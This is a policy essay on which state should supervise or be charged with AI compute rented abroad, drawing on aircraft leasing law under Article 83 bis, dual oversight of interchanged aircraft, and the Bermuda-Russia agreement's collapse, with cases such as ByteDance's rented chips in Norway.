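# Aircraft Leasing, Ship Registries and Nuclear Obligation Accounts as Models for Attributing Rented AI Compute to States

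## Who is involved when AI compute is rented abroad

AI compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. It comes from specialised chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processors, housed by the thousands in data centres. Because data centres cost so much to build, many AI developers rent chips from a cloud company, as Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) describe in *Governing Through the Cloud*. Customers need little more than a network connection, so they can be on a different continent from the chips they rent.

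Researchers have drafted international agreements that would limit or supervise compute. Any such agreement needs a rule of attribution to determine which state must report, supervise or be charged with a given amount of compute. When a company runs its own chips in its own country, almost any rule attributes the compute to the same state. When the compute is rented, different rules can attribute it to different states. The data centre may be in one country (the host state), belong to a company from another and contain chips subject to the export conditions of a third (the supplier state), while the customer's parent company is in a fourth.

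Other industries faced versions of this problem long ago. Airlines fly aircraft owned by foreign lessors, ships can change flag for the length of a hire, and a supplier's conditions on uranium still apply after it moves to another country. States have agreed on rules for each case that could serve as models for compute. How well those rules apply to rented compute depends on who does what in a rental.

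### From the chip maker to the ultimate parent

In 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, got the use of 2,304 Nvidia B200 chips in Glomfjord, Norway. Dina (2026) describes the arrangement in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*. Nscale, a British cloud company, ran the data centre. The customer on the contract was a Singapore company called Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd. A $105 million loan, with Macquarie Bank as agent, financed the chips. Neither Nscale's prospectus nor the loan agreement mentions ByteDance. The Financial Times linked Spring to ByteDance, its parent.

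Most of the parties to a rental appear in that story. Nvidia is the chip supplier, and its home government can attach conditions to the export. The chip owner holds title to the hardware, often bought with borrowed money. The cloud operator runs the servers and sells access to them. The tenant rents the compute and decides what runs on it. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the tenant's ownership chain.

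The building can belong to a separate company. In Barstow, Texas, Ionic Digital provides the site and its full 234 megawatts of capacity under a ten-year lease, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale Wins $14B Microsoft AI Deal, Secures Texas Site* (2025). Nscale is to install about 104,000 Nvidia chips there for its customer, Microsoft.

Microsoft is also an example of a reseller. Nscale (2025) announced that some 23,000 chips at its campus in Loughton, England, would power Microsoft's Azure cloud services. Microsoft is then both Nscale's tenant and the cloud operator for Azure's customers. Those customers contract with Microsoft, and Nscale has no obvious reason to know their names.

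The corporate group behind a customer can also be hard to identify, because an operator's billing records name the company that pays, which may be a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, put Spring's share of Nscale's 2025 revenue at 73%. A reader of the filings could therefore learn that one customer provided most of Nscale's revenue without learning which corporate group or country was behind that customer.

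Glomfjord is small by the standards of late 2026. Dina (2026) reported in October that the Chinese company Tencent would rent 100,000 advanced chips through data centres outside China (*Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal*).

### Who can start, see and stop the work

A tenant's control depends on what it rents. Bare servers give it the most control. SiliconANGLE (2025) described Nscale's bare-server clusters as having no preinstalled software, not even Kubernetes, a common program for spreading work over many machines. The tenant sets up its own system and runs whatever jobs it likes.

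The operator of bare servers knows whom it bills, how many chips each tenant has and for how long, and it can collect basic technical data on how the hardware is working. Heim and colleagues think this is likely to be enough to tell a large training run from inference (running a model that is already trained) and to estimate how much compute a job consumed. To learn which data went into the training or whether the tenant carried out a particular safety test, the operator would need the tenant's code and data. The operator can easily stop the work by cutting off the machines, but this ends everything running on them.

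In a managed cluster, the operator also runs the software that queues jobs and assigns them to chips. The tenant still writes the code and chooses when to submit it, but the operator now has a log of each job's size, start time and end time, and can cancel one job without stopping the others.

Nscale also sells access to finished models, as a "serverless inference service". The customer sends a request and the operator's software picks a machine to process it. The operator has loaded the model, handles every request and can refuse any individual request. Because the customer reserves no chips, there is no obvious amount of compute to attribute to it. Someone would have to divide the hours of shared machines among all the customers who used them, perhaps by their share of the requests. Heim and colleagues exclude such services from their definition of a compute provider.

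For the first two forms the accounting is much easier. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that operators already bill by the chip-hour, which is one chip reserved or used for one hour. A chip-hour converts into a number of calculations:

operations = chip-hours × 3,600 × the chip's peak operations per second × the fraction of peak actually reached

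The last term is the least reliable, because a tenant can reserve chips and leave them idle, so an invoice gives only an upper limit on the work done. Egan and Heim also contrast remote access with export. A government that lets a chip leave the country cannot recall it or control what the buyer does with it, whereas an operator can restrict or end remote access at any time. That makes the operator a natural place to apply a rule, whichever state writes it.

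### Supervision, totals and consent

Asking which state a block of compute "belongs to" can mean asking which state supervises it, which state's total it counts towards, or which state must consent to a change in its use. These could be three different states under a workable agreement.

Supervising a tenant is a continuing job that includes checking its identity, keeping records, monitoring what the machines are doing and cutting the tenant off if it breaks the rules. Heim and colleagues want operators to do much of this on behalf of governments, but a government can only make an operator do it if it has legal authority over the operator or the site, as host states usually do. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns US planners that a host government may have powers to compel a company to disclose data or alter its operations.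 The paper also treats ownership and operational control as separate questions, a distinction that aviation law has long made for leased aircraft.

A state's compute total matters if an agreement gives each state a compute budget, or if states want to compare their strength. Most published comparisons assign compute by location. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) observe in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that earlier maps of AI infrastructure tended to equate a data centre's location with control by the country around it. Counting by location adds the Glomfjord chips to Norway's total. But if the total is meant to track who is getting better at AI, the chip-hours that ByteDance bought are better evidence of China's progress than of Norway's.

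Consent is a decision made before the use changes, for example before a new tenant moves in or before chips that were serving a finished model start training a new one. Chip sellers have begun to insist on a say over tenants. They have told neoclouds (young cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) that they will supply nothing if any of the capacity goes to Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Such rentals were still legal in August 2026. The US export-control agency had built its powers around the movement of physical goods, and a rental moves none, as Stanciuc (2026) explained in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*. The US government has since curbed remote access directly, through a rule covered in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

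Supervision of a site, responsibility for its compute and control over new tenants can belong to different states. Norway could supervise the Glomfjord site while the chip-hours were charged to China's account and the United States kept a veto over new tenants. Problems arise when a treaty settles one of these matters and its readers assume it has settled the others. If an agreement only charged the Glomfjord compute to China, China would be responsible for machines that its officials had no right to inspect.

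### Territory and nationality

Under international law, a state can claim authority over a data centre on two main grounds, which Richardson and colleagues take from the *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, a standard legal reference work. The territorial principle gives a state jurisdiction over conduct that happens on its territory or has substantial effects there. The nationality principle gives it jurisdiction over its nationals, including companies, even for what they do abroad. Norway therefore has a territorial claim over Glomfjord, while Britain has a nationality claim through Nscale, as does Singapore through Spring and, if a parent company's nationality counts, China through ByteDance.

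Several governments can hold valid claims over the same servers, but a claim does not guarantee control. Which government prevails depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and treaties. The United States and China both have laws that require their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would likewise need to negotiate with host countries if it tried to regulate foreign data centres through their operators.

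To estimate how often the two principles point to different states, Richardson and colleagues compiled a dataset of 775 data centre projects outside the United States. In 2024, they searched for projects in 193 countries by putting a standard question to the AI search tool Perplexity, then searching manually where it found nothing clear. They found projects in 123 countries. Researchers reviewed every entry by hand and took no facts from the AI summaries. The projects, some of which were still planned, represent about $360 billion of investment. A company counted as the operator if it ran the data centre or provided the cloud service in it, but not if it only lent money or delivered hardware. The study uses investment value as a stand-in for computing capacity because the number of chips is public for only a few projects.

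| Operator's nationality | Projects | Investment value | AI projects | AI investment value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| China (including sites inside China) | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Same country as the site (China excluded) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Any other foreign country | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

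US companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects in the sample, but their projects are large and account for nearly half of the total value. Richardson and colleagues put the share of value under foreign operators at about 53%, but that figure appears to include Chinese companies' sites inside China, which are domestic. Counting only the sites Chinese companies operate elsewhere, which make up 1% of the value, lowers the share to roughly 49%. For about half of the sample by value, then, attributing a project by territory gives a different government than attributing it by the operator's nationality.

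No operator is identified for 36% of the value. US companies account for about 75% of the value of projects with a known operator, so the 48% US share may well be too low, although the scarcity of public data on China biases it upward. Richardson and colleagues combine the 48% with an estimate by Synergy Research Group that 54% of the world's capacity is in the United States, which gives a US reach of about 76% (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). Using 75% instead of 48% gives about 88%. Neither figure deserves much weight, particularly because the Synergy estimate comes from a count of hyperscale data centres, the very large sites of the biggest cloud companies. Still, it seems safe to conclude that the United States can claim authority over a great deal of compute on other states' soil.

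The study is less useful on tenants, because a company that only rents compute fits none of the groups it coded, which were operators, financial sponsors, hardware suppliers and owners. A site like Glomfjord would appear as Norwegian by territory and British by operator, and its links to Singapore and China would not appear at all.

### Location in draft AI treaties

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent draft. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft proposes a coalition, led by the US and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Any cluster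 with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access.

Under this draft, supervision depends on where the hardware is. Article I obliges each party to prevent the forbidden development "within their borders and jurisdictions", and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) likewise describes a duty not to let others within a party's jurisdiction carry it out. The meaning of "borders" is clear, but "jurisdictions" could include a party's companies abroad, under the nationality principle, or it could just mean territory. Article II defines twenty terms but not "jurisdiction".

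Neither article mentions foreign tenants, but Article I allows only the agreement's parties to take part in AI work that needs international supervision to be acceptable, or to own and run chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Read broadly, this excludes a tenant from a state that has not joined, even if the data centre is in a state that has. The parties are states, while the tenants, owners and operators are mostly companies, so somebody has to decide which companies count as a party's own. If the test is where a company is registered, one from outside the coalition could set up a subsidiary in a member state and rent from there. Going by the ultimate parent instead would close that route, but inspectors would then have to trace ownership chains of the kind that Nscale's filings left incomplete.

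Scher and colleagues can leave this open, at least for supervision, because their draft contains no national budgets. The ceiling applies to each training run, whoever is behind it, so an on-site inspector can check a run without knowing which state it counts toward. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an earlier text that Andrea Miotti worked on, also had a worldwide limit on AI systems as its main provision. An agreement that gave each state an allowance, or slowed one country's growth relative to another's, would need a rule for tenants. Even a flat ceiling leaves open whether responsibility for a foreign tenant's breach lies with the host state that failed to stop the run, the tenant's home state or both.

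### A standard rental

A fixed example makes it easier to compare rules. Suppose that a data centre in State C holds 10,000 AI chips, which were supplied under State A's export conditions. A company from State B owns and runs the chips. A subsidiary of a parent company in State D is registered in State C and reserves 6,000 of them for 90 days.

Over those 90 days, the whole site has 10,000 × 24 × 90 = 21.6 million chip-hours. The tenant has 6,000 × 24 × 90 = 12.96 million of these, or 60%, which leaves 8.64 million for the operator and its other customers.

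If the chips were H100s, with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and ran at half that speed, they would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations over the tenant's reservation. That is 23 times the MIRI draft's proposed ceiling for a training run, and the tenant would pass it on the fourth day.

A deal of almost exactly this size was reported in December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026), Tencent intends to rent about 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are newer and faster than the H100, from Nscale in Indonesia. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) shows that the Financial Times got the figure from unnamed sources. Neither article names the company that would sign for Tencent. The table applies five possible attribution rules to the standard rental and to Nscale's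 two real ones.

| If the compute goes to the state … | Standard rental | ByteDance in Norway, 2025 | Tencent in Indonesia, planned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| where the chips stand | C | Norway | Indonesia |
| of the cloud operator | B | United Kingdom | United Kingdom |
| where the tenant is registered | C | Singapore | Not reported |
| of the ultimate parent | D | China | China |
| whose export conditions apply | A | United States | United States |

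Attributing compute to the state where the tenant is registered lets a corporate group choose the state by choosing which subsidiary signs the contract. In the Norwegian case, this rule attributes the compute to Singapore, although the chips, the operator and the ultimate parent are all elsewhere, and ByteDance could have changed the result by signing through a subsidiary registered in another state. This problem is not visible in the standard rental, where the tenant's registration and the location of the chips both lead to State C. The operator row has a milder form of the same weakness, since the contract with Spring names "an Nscale company", and a cloud group can also choose which of its subsidiaries signs.

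## Leased aircraft and the transfer of oversight under Article 83 bis

Aircraft, like ships, have a nationality. Article 17 of the Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on international civil aviation, reads, "Aircraft have the nationality of the State in which they are registered" (Abeyratne 2014, *Article 17 Nationality of Aircraft*). Under Article 18, an aircraft can change registers but cannot validly be on two at once (Abeyratne 2014, *Article 18 Dual Registration*). In 2022, the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, called on Russia to stop breaking the rule against dual registration, according to AviTrader's *ICAO calls on Russian Federation to cease dual registration of its aircraft*.

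An aircraft's nationality creates duties for the State of Registry, the state where the aircraft is registered. *Public Law Aspects of Lease, Charter and Interchange of Aircraft* (von Erlach, 1990) explains that this state must make its aircraft follow the rules of the air, certify that they are fit to fly and license their crews. The state is responsible to other states if it fails in these duties. This works well when an airline registers its aircraft at home, because the authority that certifies them is in the same country as the airline's managers and workshops.

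In 1944 few airlines leased aircraft. The practice spread from the mid-1960s because it gave airlines new aircraft without having to buy them. Guinness Peat Aviation, one of the two main leasing companies, owned about 20 aircraft in 1983 and 165 by early 1989, and it ordered another 308 that year. Many leased aircraft stayed on a foreign register. For example, two wide-bodied jets that Swissair leased from an American company kept their US registration. The United States therefore remained responsible for their airworthiness, and a team from its Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to enforce American requirements on them.

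Switzerland was the State of the Operator in that case, the state where the airline operating the aircraft has its principal place of business. It was much better placed than the United States to supervise Swissair, but the Chicago Convention gave the duties to the United States.

### Why delegation was not enough

In 1961 a diplomatic conference in Guadalajara asked ICAO to study the problem, but an ICAO subcommittee decided that it was not urgent enough to justify amending the Convention. Two states could already agree that the State of the Operator would carry out inspections, and some did. But a bilateral agreement did not bind other states, so a third state could still hold the State of Registry responsible. By 1974 ICAO's Council had added a note to the Convention's technical annexes urging any State of Registry that could not carry out its functions to delegate them, but a state that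 did so remained responsible.

ICAO's lawyers considered a separate treaty, but this would have produced two treaties on the same subject. They also considered writing the solution into the annexes, but any state can depart from an annex by declaring a difference. They chose an amendment instead, and ICAO's Assembly adopted Article 83 bis in 1980 with no votes against it.

Ratification was slow. The amendment needed 98 ratifications and had 52 by August 1989. Ireland, the home of Guinness Peat Aviation, had not yet ratified it. Von Erlach found no substantive objection behind the delay and suggested that governments had more urgent business, or wrongly believed that ratifying would force them to change their laws at once. The article came into force on 20 June 1997. By February 2026, 182 of ICAO's 193 member states were parties, according to *Article 83 bis and the Registration of Aeronautical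 Agreements* (Vaugeois, 2026).

### What the article allows

Paragraph (a) applies when an operator based in one state flies an aircraft from another state's register under a "lease, charter or interchange" or similar arrangement. A charter here is a short hire, often between airlines. In an interchange, one airline hands an aircraft over to another for a period. The drafters defined none of these terms, partly because national laws differ so much that a definition might have delayed ratification.

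The State of Registry may then transfer some or all of four groups of duties:

| Article of the Chicago Convention | What the State of Registry normally does |
| --- | --- |
| 12 | Makes sure that the aircraft follows the rules of the air |
| 30 | Licenses the aircraft's radio station and the people who operate it |
| 31 | Certifies that the aircraft is airworthy |
| 32(a) | Licenses the pilots and other flight crew, or validates their foreign licences |

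Under Article 83 bis, oversight duties can be transferred only to the State of the Operator, which is the state where the operator has its principal place of business or, if it has none, its permanent residence. Two governments cannot use the article to give the duties to the state where the aircraft is parked unless the operator is also based there.

Once an agreement transfers a duty to another state, the State of Registry is "relieved of responsibility" for it. This is the main difference from the old practice of delegation, under which another state did the work but the State of Registry remained answerable for it. Transfer is voluntary, and ratifying the article does not itself transfer any duty. ICAO's *Safety Aspects of Economic Liberalization and Article 83 bis* (2015) emphasises that every duty stays with the State of Registry unless a specific agreement clearly reassigns it. A state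 that makes such an agreement with one partner does not have to offer it to others.

An Article 83 bis agreement does not change an aircraft's nationality, because Article 17 is not among the provisions under which duties can be transferred. CASA's *(OPS.27) Article 83 bis agreement* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority, gives the example of an Australian aircraft that flies only in America. Depending on its terms, an agreement with the FAA can put the aircraft under American aviation legislation instead of Australian, though the aircraft remains Australian. Shipping law is more flexible about nationality, since a bareboat charter (the hire of a ship without crew) can allow the ship to fly another flag for the length of the hire.

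Paragraph (b) deals with third states, which need to know about a transfer because their inspectors check visiting aircraft. ICAO's *Manual of Procedures for Operations Inspection, Certification and Continued Surveillance* classes a crew licence without proper validation from the State of Registry as a major finding, the most serious grade. An inspector unaware of a transfer could object to a valid licence from the State of the Operator. A transfer binds a third state once ICAO has registered the agreement and made it public, or once either state that made the agreement has notified the third state directly. France, Canada and Algeria proposed direct notification during the drafting because a short lease could expire before ICAO published the agreement. The agreement must still be registered afterwards. States that have not ratified Article 83 bis can ignore the transfer and continue to treat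 the State of Registry as responsible.

### One agreement, from negotiation to airport inspection

CASA's guide describes the steps towards such an agreement when a foreign airline wants to lease an aircraft on the Australian register. The aircraft's registered operator, the airline and the two countries' aviation authorities first discuss whether an agreement is practical. The authorities must also check that their national laws permit a transfer, and Australia should assess how well the other state supervises its airlines.

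The heads of the two authorities then sign a formal agreement dividing responsibilities between them. A schedule lists each aircraft by type, registration mark and serial number. In CASA's model text, Australia transfers responsibility for crew licensing, enforcement of the rules of the air and many duties concerning aircraft operation. It keeps responsibility for airworthiness, except for approving the small maintenance stations the airline uses away from its main base. The authorities also exchange letters, sign a more detailed agreement on delegated functions and another on airworthiness, register the result with ICAO, and publish a notice in Australia's official gazette.

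After the transfer, Australia's CASA can still inspect or audit, with reasonable notice, to check that the other state is performing the duties it took on. Officials from both sides meet every six months at first. If the airline wants to sub-lease the aircraft, the airline's authority must tell CASA beforehand. Vaugeois likewise lists monitoring the other state's oversight among the continuing tasks of a State of Registry. The State of Registry is legally relieved of the transferred duties, but ICAO evidently wants it to keep monitoring how they are carried out.

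States have registered their agreements on a website since 2020, according to ICAO's *Website of Aeronautical Agreements and Arrangements* (2022). Under the process in ICAO's *WAGMAR User Guide*, one state uploads the signed agreement, selects the duties to be transferred and enters the aircraft. The entry stays pending, without a registration number, until the other state approves it. If either state later adds or removes an aircraft, the entry counts as modified until the other confirms the change. The site can produce a summary for each aircraft, and anyone can look up an aircraft by serial number or registration mark.

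The aircraft must carry a certified copy of the one-page summary of the Article 83 bis agreement. ICAO's *Safety Aspects of Economic Liberalization and Article 83 bis* (2018) gave 5 November 2020 as the date this requirement would take effect. An inspector at a foreign airport can use the summary to see which duties have been transferred, to which state and for how long, without reading the full agreement.

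States that expect many leases between them do not need to negotiate a new agreement for each one. ICAO's *Article 83 bis*, a set of slides from the task force that revised the guidance, describes framework agreements that set the terms once and list the aircraft in schedules that the states update. *Aruba and Kazakhstan welcome Alpha Sky to their ICAO 83 bis agreement* (Ermolenko, 2024) reports that the two states added the operator Alpha Sky to their standing agreement.

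### Few agreements, and many that transferred nothing

For many years the article was disappointing in practice. ICAO's *Safety Aspects of Economic Liberalization and Article 83 bis* (2013) counted 147 registered agreements nearly 16 years after the article came into force. They involved 51 states, although 162 had ratified it. About 80 more were awaiting registration by ICAO.

ICAO's audit teams found that most of the agreements they reviewed transferred none of the duties in the four articles. The two states had only listed surveillance tasks that the State of the Operator already had. The agreements that did transfer duties mostly covered pilot licences, and fewer than a handful transferred the certification of airworthiness. The audits also found that 68% of the parties had not adapted their laws and procedures to allow for transfers. These states had promised to recognise other countries'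 transfers but had given their own officials no clear basis for doing so.

In ICAO's *Draft Report on the Work of the Legal Committee* (2013), a working group warned that an agreement that transfers no responsibility could, once on a public register, mislead third states into believing that responsibility had moved. ICAO could not screen out such agreements because it had neither the legal mandate nor the staff to examine the substance of what states submitted.

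This was partly because officials often did not understand what the article was for. Procedure also got in the way, because although ICAO advises that aviation authorities should be able to sign these agreements themselves, some constitutions require the signature of a minister or even the cabinet, which is disproportionate for the lease of one aircraft. The preference for pilot licences over airworthiness is harder to explain. It may reflect the interests of owners, who want the aircraft back in a condition that their own authority will accept.

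By October 2015 the number of registered agreements under Article 83 bis had grown to 365, partly because ICAO had been working through its backlog. ICAO had also registered 5,262 other aeronautical agreements, mostly treaties on traffic rights. Vaugeois's figure of more than 5,500 registrations on the website in February 2026 covers aeronautical agreements of every kind. If the 2015 proportions still held, only about 6% of them would be transfers of oversight.

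The website addresses part of the problem. States must now select which duties they are transferring, which many of the early agreements did not specify, and both States must approve the entry. The website cannot show whether the State of the Operator performs those duties well.

### Dry leases, wet leases and operational control

Which state is the State of the Operator depends on who operates the aircraft, and for a leased aircraft that depends on the type of lease. In a dry lease, the lessor, which may be a bank, supplies an aircraft without crew. According to guidance from the Civil Aviation Authority of Sri Lanka, the lessee flies it under its own air operator certificate, the licence that a state gives an airline after examining it. NCAA's *Aircraft Lease Arrangements* (2023), written for Nigeria's inspectors, adds that the lessee is expected to take on the key responsibilities for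 maintenance as well as for flying.

A wet lease includes the crew, and ICAO's *Aircraft Lease Arrangements for Commercial Air Transport* also lists maintenance and insurance. The aircraft flies under the lessor's certificate. If the lessor is an airline using aircraft from its own country's register, the State of Registry and the State of the Operator are the same, so there is no oversight to transfer. Wet leases can qualify for Article 83 bis in theory, but ICAO's task force thought the article was best suited to long dry leases.

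Both categories depend on who has operational control. Indonesia's *Peraturan Direktorat Jenderal Nomor KP 127 Tahun 2016* (2016) defines operational control as "authority over the initiation, continuation, diversion or termination of a flight", exercised for the sake of safety and regular, efficient service. CASA uses nearly the same words. Under the Indonesian rules, the lessee normally has operational control of a dry-leased aircraft. Authorities do not rely only on the contract's label. A foreign airline that uses ICAO's model form to apply to fly a wet-leased aircraft must attach an approval that identifies which operator has operational control.

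The definition concerns decisions about particular flights, so a company can own an aircraft, finance it and earn money from every hour it flies without being its operator.

### Aircraft that change operator within hours

These steps take time, and some airlines exchange aircraft too quickly to complete them. Von Erlach gives an early example in which Air New Zealand flies an aircraft from Auckland to San Francisco and British Airways flies it on to London. The aircraft earns money instead of standing idle, but its operator changes between the two flights.

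Such exchanges became routine in South America. *The Dual Oversight Model for the Interchange of Aircraft from Different States* (2013), a paper that 22 members of the Latin American Civil Aviation Commission (LACAC) submitted to an ICAO conference, reported 25,000 interchanges a year, some by the hour. The states concerned had stopped trying to transfer responsibility each time. Under their "dual oversight" agreements, the State of Registry keeps its duties, including full control over airworthiness, and the State of the Operator keeps its own. However, the State of Registry must now accept inspections by the State of the Operator, even where both check the same thing.

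Brazil's *Challenges and Perspectives of Aircraft Interchange Between Airlines* (2018) gives the best evidence that Article 83 bis is a tool for long leases. Brazilian officials reviewed 76 registered agreements and found only two for leases shorter than six months. In the interchanges Brazil had approved, by contrast, two airlines passed control of one aircraft back and forth within a few days. Each controlled it for a similar share of the time, so transferring oversight duties to either state made little sense.

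Dual oversight also had defects. Brazil found that national rules differed on details such as flight recorders and survival kits, so an airline could be flying a borrowed aircraft that did not meet the requirements for the rest of its fleet. Brazil's revised model makes the borrowing airline comply with its own state's operating rules where safety requires it. Brazil said the arrangement worked because the airlines often belonged to the same corporate group and shared maintenance systems, and because the authorities were from neighbouring states with similar regulations and good relations.

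A European paper in the Council of the European Union's *Preparation of the 40th ICAO Assembly* (2019) argues that Article 83 bis may not be enough for complex cross-border operations, and suggests that the responsible state could let the state where the activity takes place do some of the oversight. A specialist group at ICAO now works on short-term interchange, which it describes as a very rapid dry lease or a succession of them. The group also covers airlines in different countries that have the same parent company and share crews. The basic difficulty remains that other states have to know who is responsible at any given moment, which is why ICAO's task force wanted registration in nearly real time.

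### Is the tenant the operator of rented chips?

Article 83 bis covers aircraft, so it applies to rented chips only by analogy. The standard rental shows how far the analogy holds. In that rental, the chips are in State C, the cloud operator is from State B, and the tenant is a State C subsidiary of a parent company in State D.

The definition of operational control applies fairly well to rented compute if a computing job takes the place of a flight. "Diversion" then means moving the job to other machines or changing what it does.

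| Decision about a job | Bare servers | Managed cluster | Access to a finished model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start it | Tenant | Tenant submits it, cloud operator's software starts it | Customer sends a request, cloud operator's software runs it |
| Let it continue | Tenant | Either can stop it | Cloud operator |
| Divert it | Tenant | Cloud operator moves it, tenant changes its code | Cloud operator |
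| End it | Tenant, or the cloud operator by cutting off the machines | Either | Cloud operator |

The tenant is the operator of bare servers, even though the cloud company can cut them off. A leasing company can likewise take back an aircraft when an airline stops paying, but the airline is still the operator during the lease. The server rental differs from a dry lease only in maintenance. An airline maintains the aircraft it dry-leases, whereas the cloud company from State B powers, cools and repairs the servers throughout the rental.

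A managed cluster is closer to a wet lease, with the cloud operator's scheduling software and staff in place of the crew. The comparison is weaker here because the cloud operator may not know what the tenant is training, whereas a wet lessor's pilots know where they are flying. Treating the cloud operator like an aircraft operator would put the duties on a company that can stop a forbidden training run but might not recognise one. The aviation approach is easier to apply to access to a finished model, because the cloud operator does nearly everything and the customer is more like a passenger.

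The State of the Operator therefore depends on the form of the rental. For a managed cluster, it is State B. For bare servers, it is the state where the tenant has its principal place of business, which may differ from where the tenant is registered. Von Erlach notes that common-law courts look for the place where a company's executive and main administrative functions are. If the tenant is a subsidiary that exists in State C only on paper, and its headquarters in State D makes all its decisions, the State of the Operator would be State D. If the subsidiary has real managers in State C, the State of the Operator is State C.

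This test is harder to manipulate than registration, but it does not follow ownership up to the ultimate parent. An airline group with certificates in four countries has four States of the Operator. Attribution of the ByteDance chips in Norway would depend on whether anyone in Singapore actually ran Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd., and a group that wanted its chips attributed to Singapore could probably hire enough people there to meet the test.

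In aviation, a state knows which airlines it is responsible for because it has examined them and issued their certificates. Computing has no equivalent, so an agreement on compute would need something similar for large tenants. Otherwise, a state could receive duties over a company it had never heard of.

### What State C could hand over

The other half of the model needs a State of Registry, but there is no international register of AI chips, so a treaty would have to create one. It could put the chips on State B's register because the owner is from there, but State C seems the better choice. Aircraft need a nationality because some state has to stay responsible for them wherever they go. The rented chips stay in one building in State C, which its inspectors can visit on any day.

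If State C holds the register and the tenant's principal place of business is in State D, the two states could sign an agreement modelled on Article 83 bis. State D might take over the checks on the tenant's identity and staff, which correspond roughly to crew licensing, and enforce the rules on permitted jobs. State C would still inspect the hardware, as Australia keeps responsibility for airworthiness in CASA's model text. This division makes some sense because State D can question the parent's managers and demand its records, while State C can count chips and see how much power they draw.

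But Article 83 bis was created to bring supervision closer to leased aircraft, because the State of Registry is usually far from the operation and the State of the Operator is close to it. Rented chips are already in the host state, so a transfer to State D would move supervision away from them. The case for a transfer is therefore limited to duties that concern the tenant rather than the site.

The two governments' motives are a bigger problem. In aviation, both authorities want the aircraft to land safely. Under a treaty that limits training runs, State D may want its company's run to succeed even if it is illegal, and State C would no longer be responsible for whatever oversight it had transferred. State C might even welcome that if it valued the rental income. It could refuse the transfer, or reserve a right to inspect as Australia does, but neither precaution helps if it would rather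 not know whether the run is legal.

Dual oversight looks safer, because State C would stay responsible while State D added its own supervision of the tenant. It would also suit the standard 90-day rental, which is shorter than almost all of the agreements in Brazil's sample, which lasted at least six months. The tenant could pass the MIRI draft's ceiling within days, quite possibly before the two governments had finished exchanging letters. But dual oversight has worked among friendly neighbours with similar rules. States C and D might be on opposite sides of an AI race, and State C may not want State D's officials in the building.

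An Article 83 bis agreement lists whole aircraft by serial number. States C and D could list 6,000 particular chips the same way, provided the cloud operator did not move the tenant to others when some failed or another customer needed them.

The tenant's chip-hours would stay in State C's total even if State C transferred every duty it could, just as an Australian aircraft remains Australian when its oversight is transferred. Aviation has never needed a rule for counting use towards a state's total, because no treaty rations flying hours between states. The model does not include State A, the supplier state. The closest equivalent to its say over new tenants is the sub-lease clause in CASA's text, but notice under that clause goes to the State of Registry, which would be State C in the standard rental.

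## Bermuda, Russia and the aircraft that were not returned

An agreement under Article 83 bis works only if both governments keep to it. The one between Bermuda and Russia collapsed within a month of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, while hundreds of leased airliners were in Russia.

Bermuda, a British Overseas Territory, made the agreement with the United Kingdom's authorisation. Under it, 30 Russian operators flew more than 700 Bermuda-registered aircraft, according to the Bermuda Civil Aviation Authority's *Article 83bis Agreement Bermuda-Russian Federation* (2022). Many of the aircraft belonged to Irish leasing companies. Some Russian airlines leased most of their fleets. Ural Airlines leased 50 of its 53 aircraft from EU, British or American lessors, and S7, Russia's largest private airline, leased 84 of its 108. The figures for both airlines come from *Russian Aircraft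 Lessor Policy Claims* (Butcher, 2025), a later London judgment on who would pay for the aircraft.

Bermuda had transferred responsibility for personnel licensing and the rules of the air to Russia but had kept responsibility for airworthiness, much the same split as in CASA's model text.

### How sanctions stopped the inspections

To certify an aircraft in Russia, Bermuda needed to send inspectors there, and it relied on approved workshops, genuine parts and current technical data from the manufacturers. The Bermuda Civil Aviation Authority's *The Provisional Suspension of Certificates of Airworthiness, of Those Bermuda Registered Aircraft* (2022) explains that EU, US and British sanctions interfered with all of these. An EU regulation of 25 February restricted Bermuda's own inspections and audits, and the British government advised that Russia was unsafe for its inspectors. Airbus and Boeing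 could no longer send Russian airlines the data needed to keep their aircraft airworthy. Workshops in the EU had to limit their services, and suppliers could not sell parts for use in Russia.

The sanctions also required EU lessors to end their Russian leases by 28 March. Bermuda knew that some airlines were still flying aircraft after the leases had ended. The sanctions targeted Russian aviation, but they also prevented the State of Registry from finding out what condition its aircraft were in.

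Bermuda began suspending the certificates of individual aircraft on 2 March. On 11 March it decided to suspend the rest from 23:59 UTC the next day. For aircraft in the air at that time, the suspension took effect on landing, according to the Bermuda Civil Aviation Authority's *International Sanctions Press Statement* (2022).

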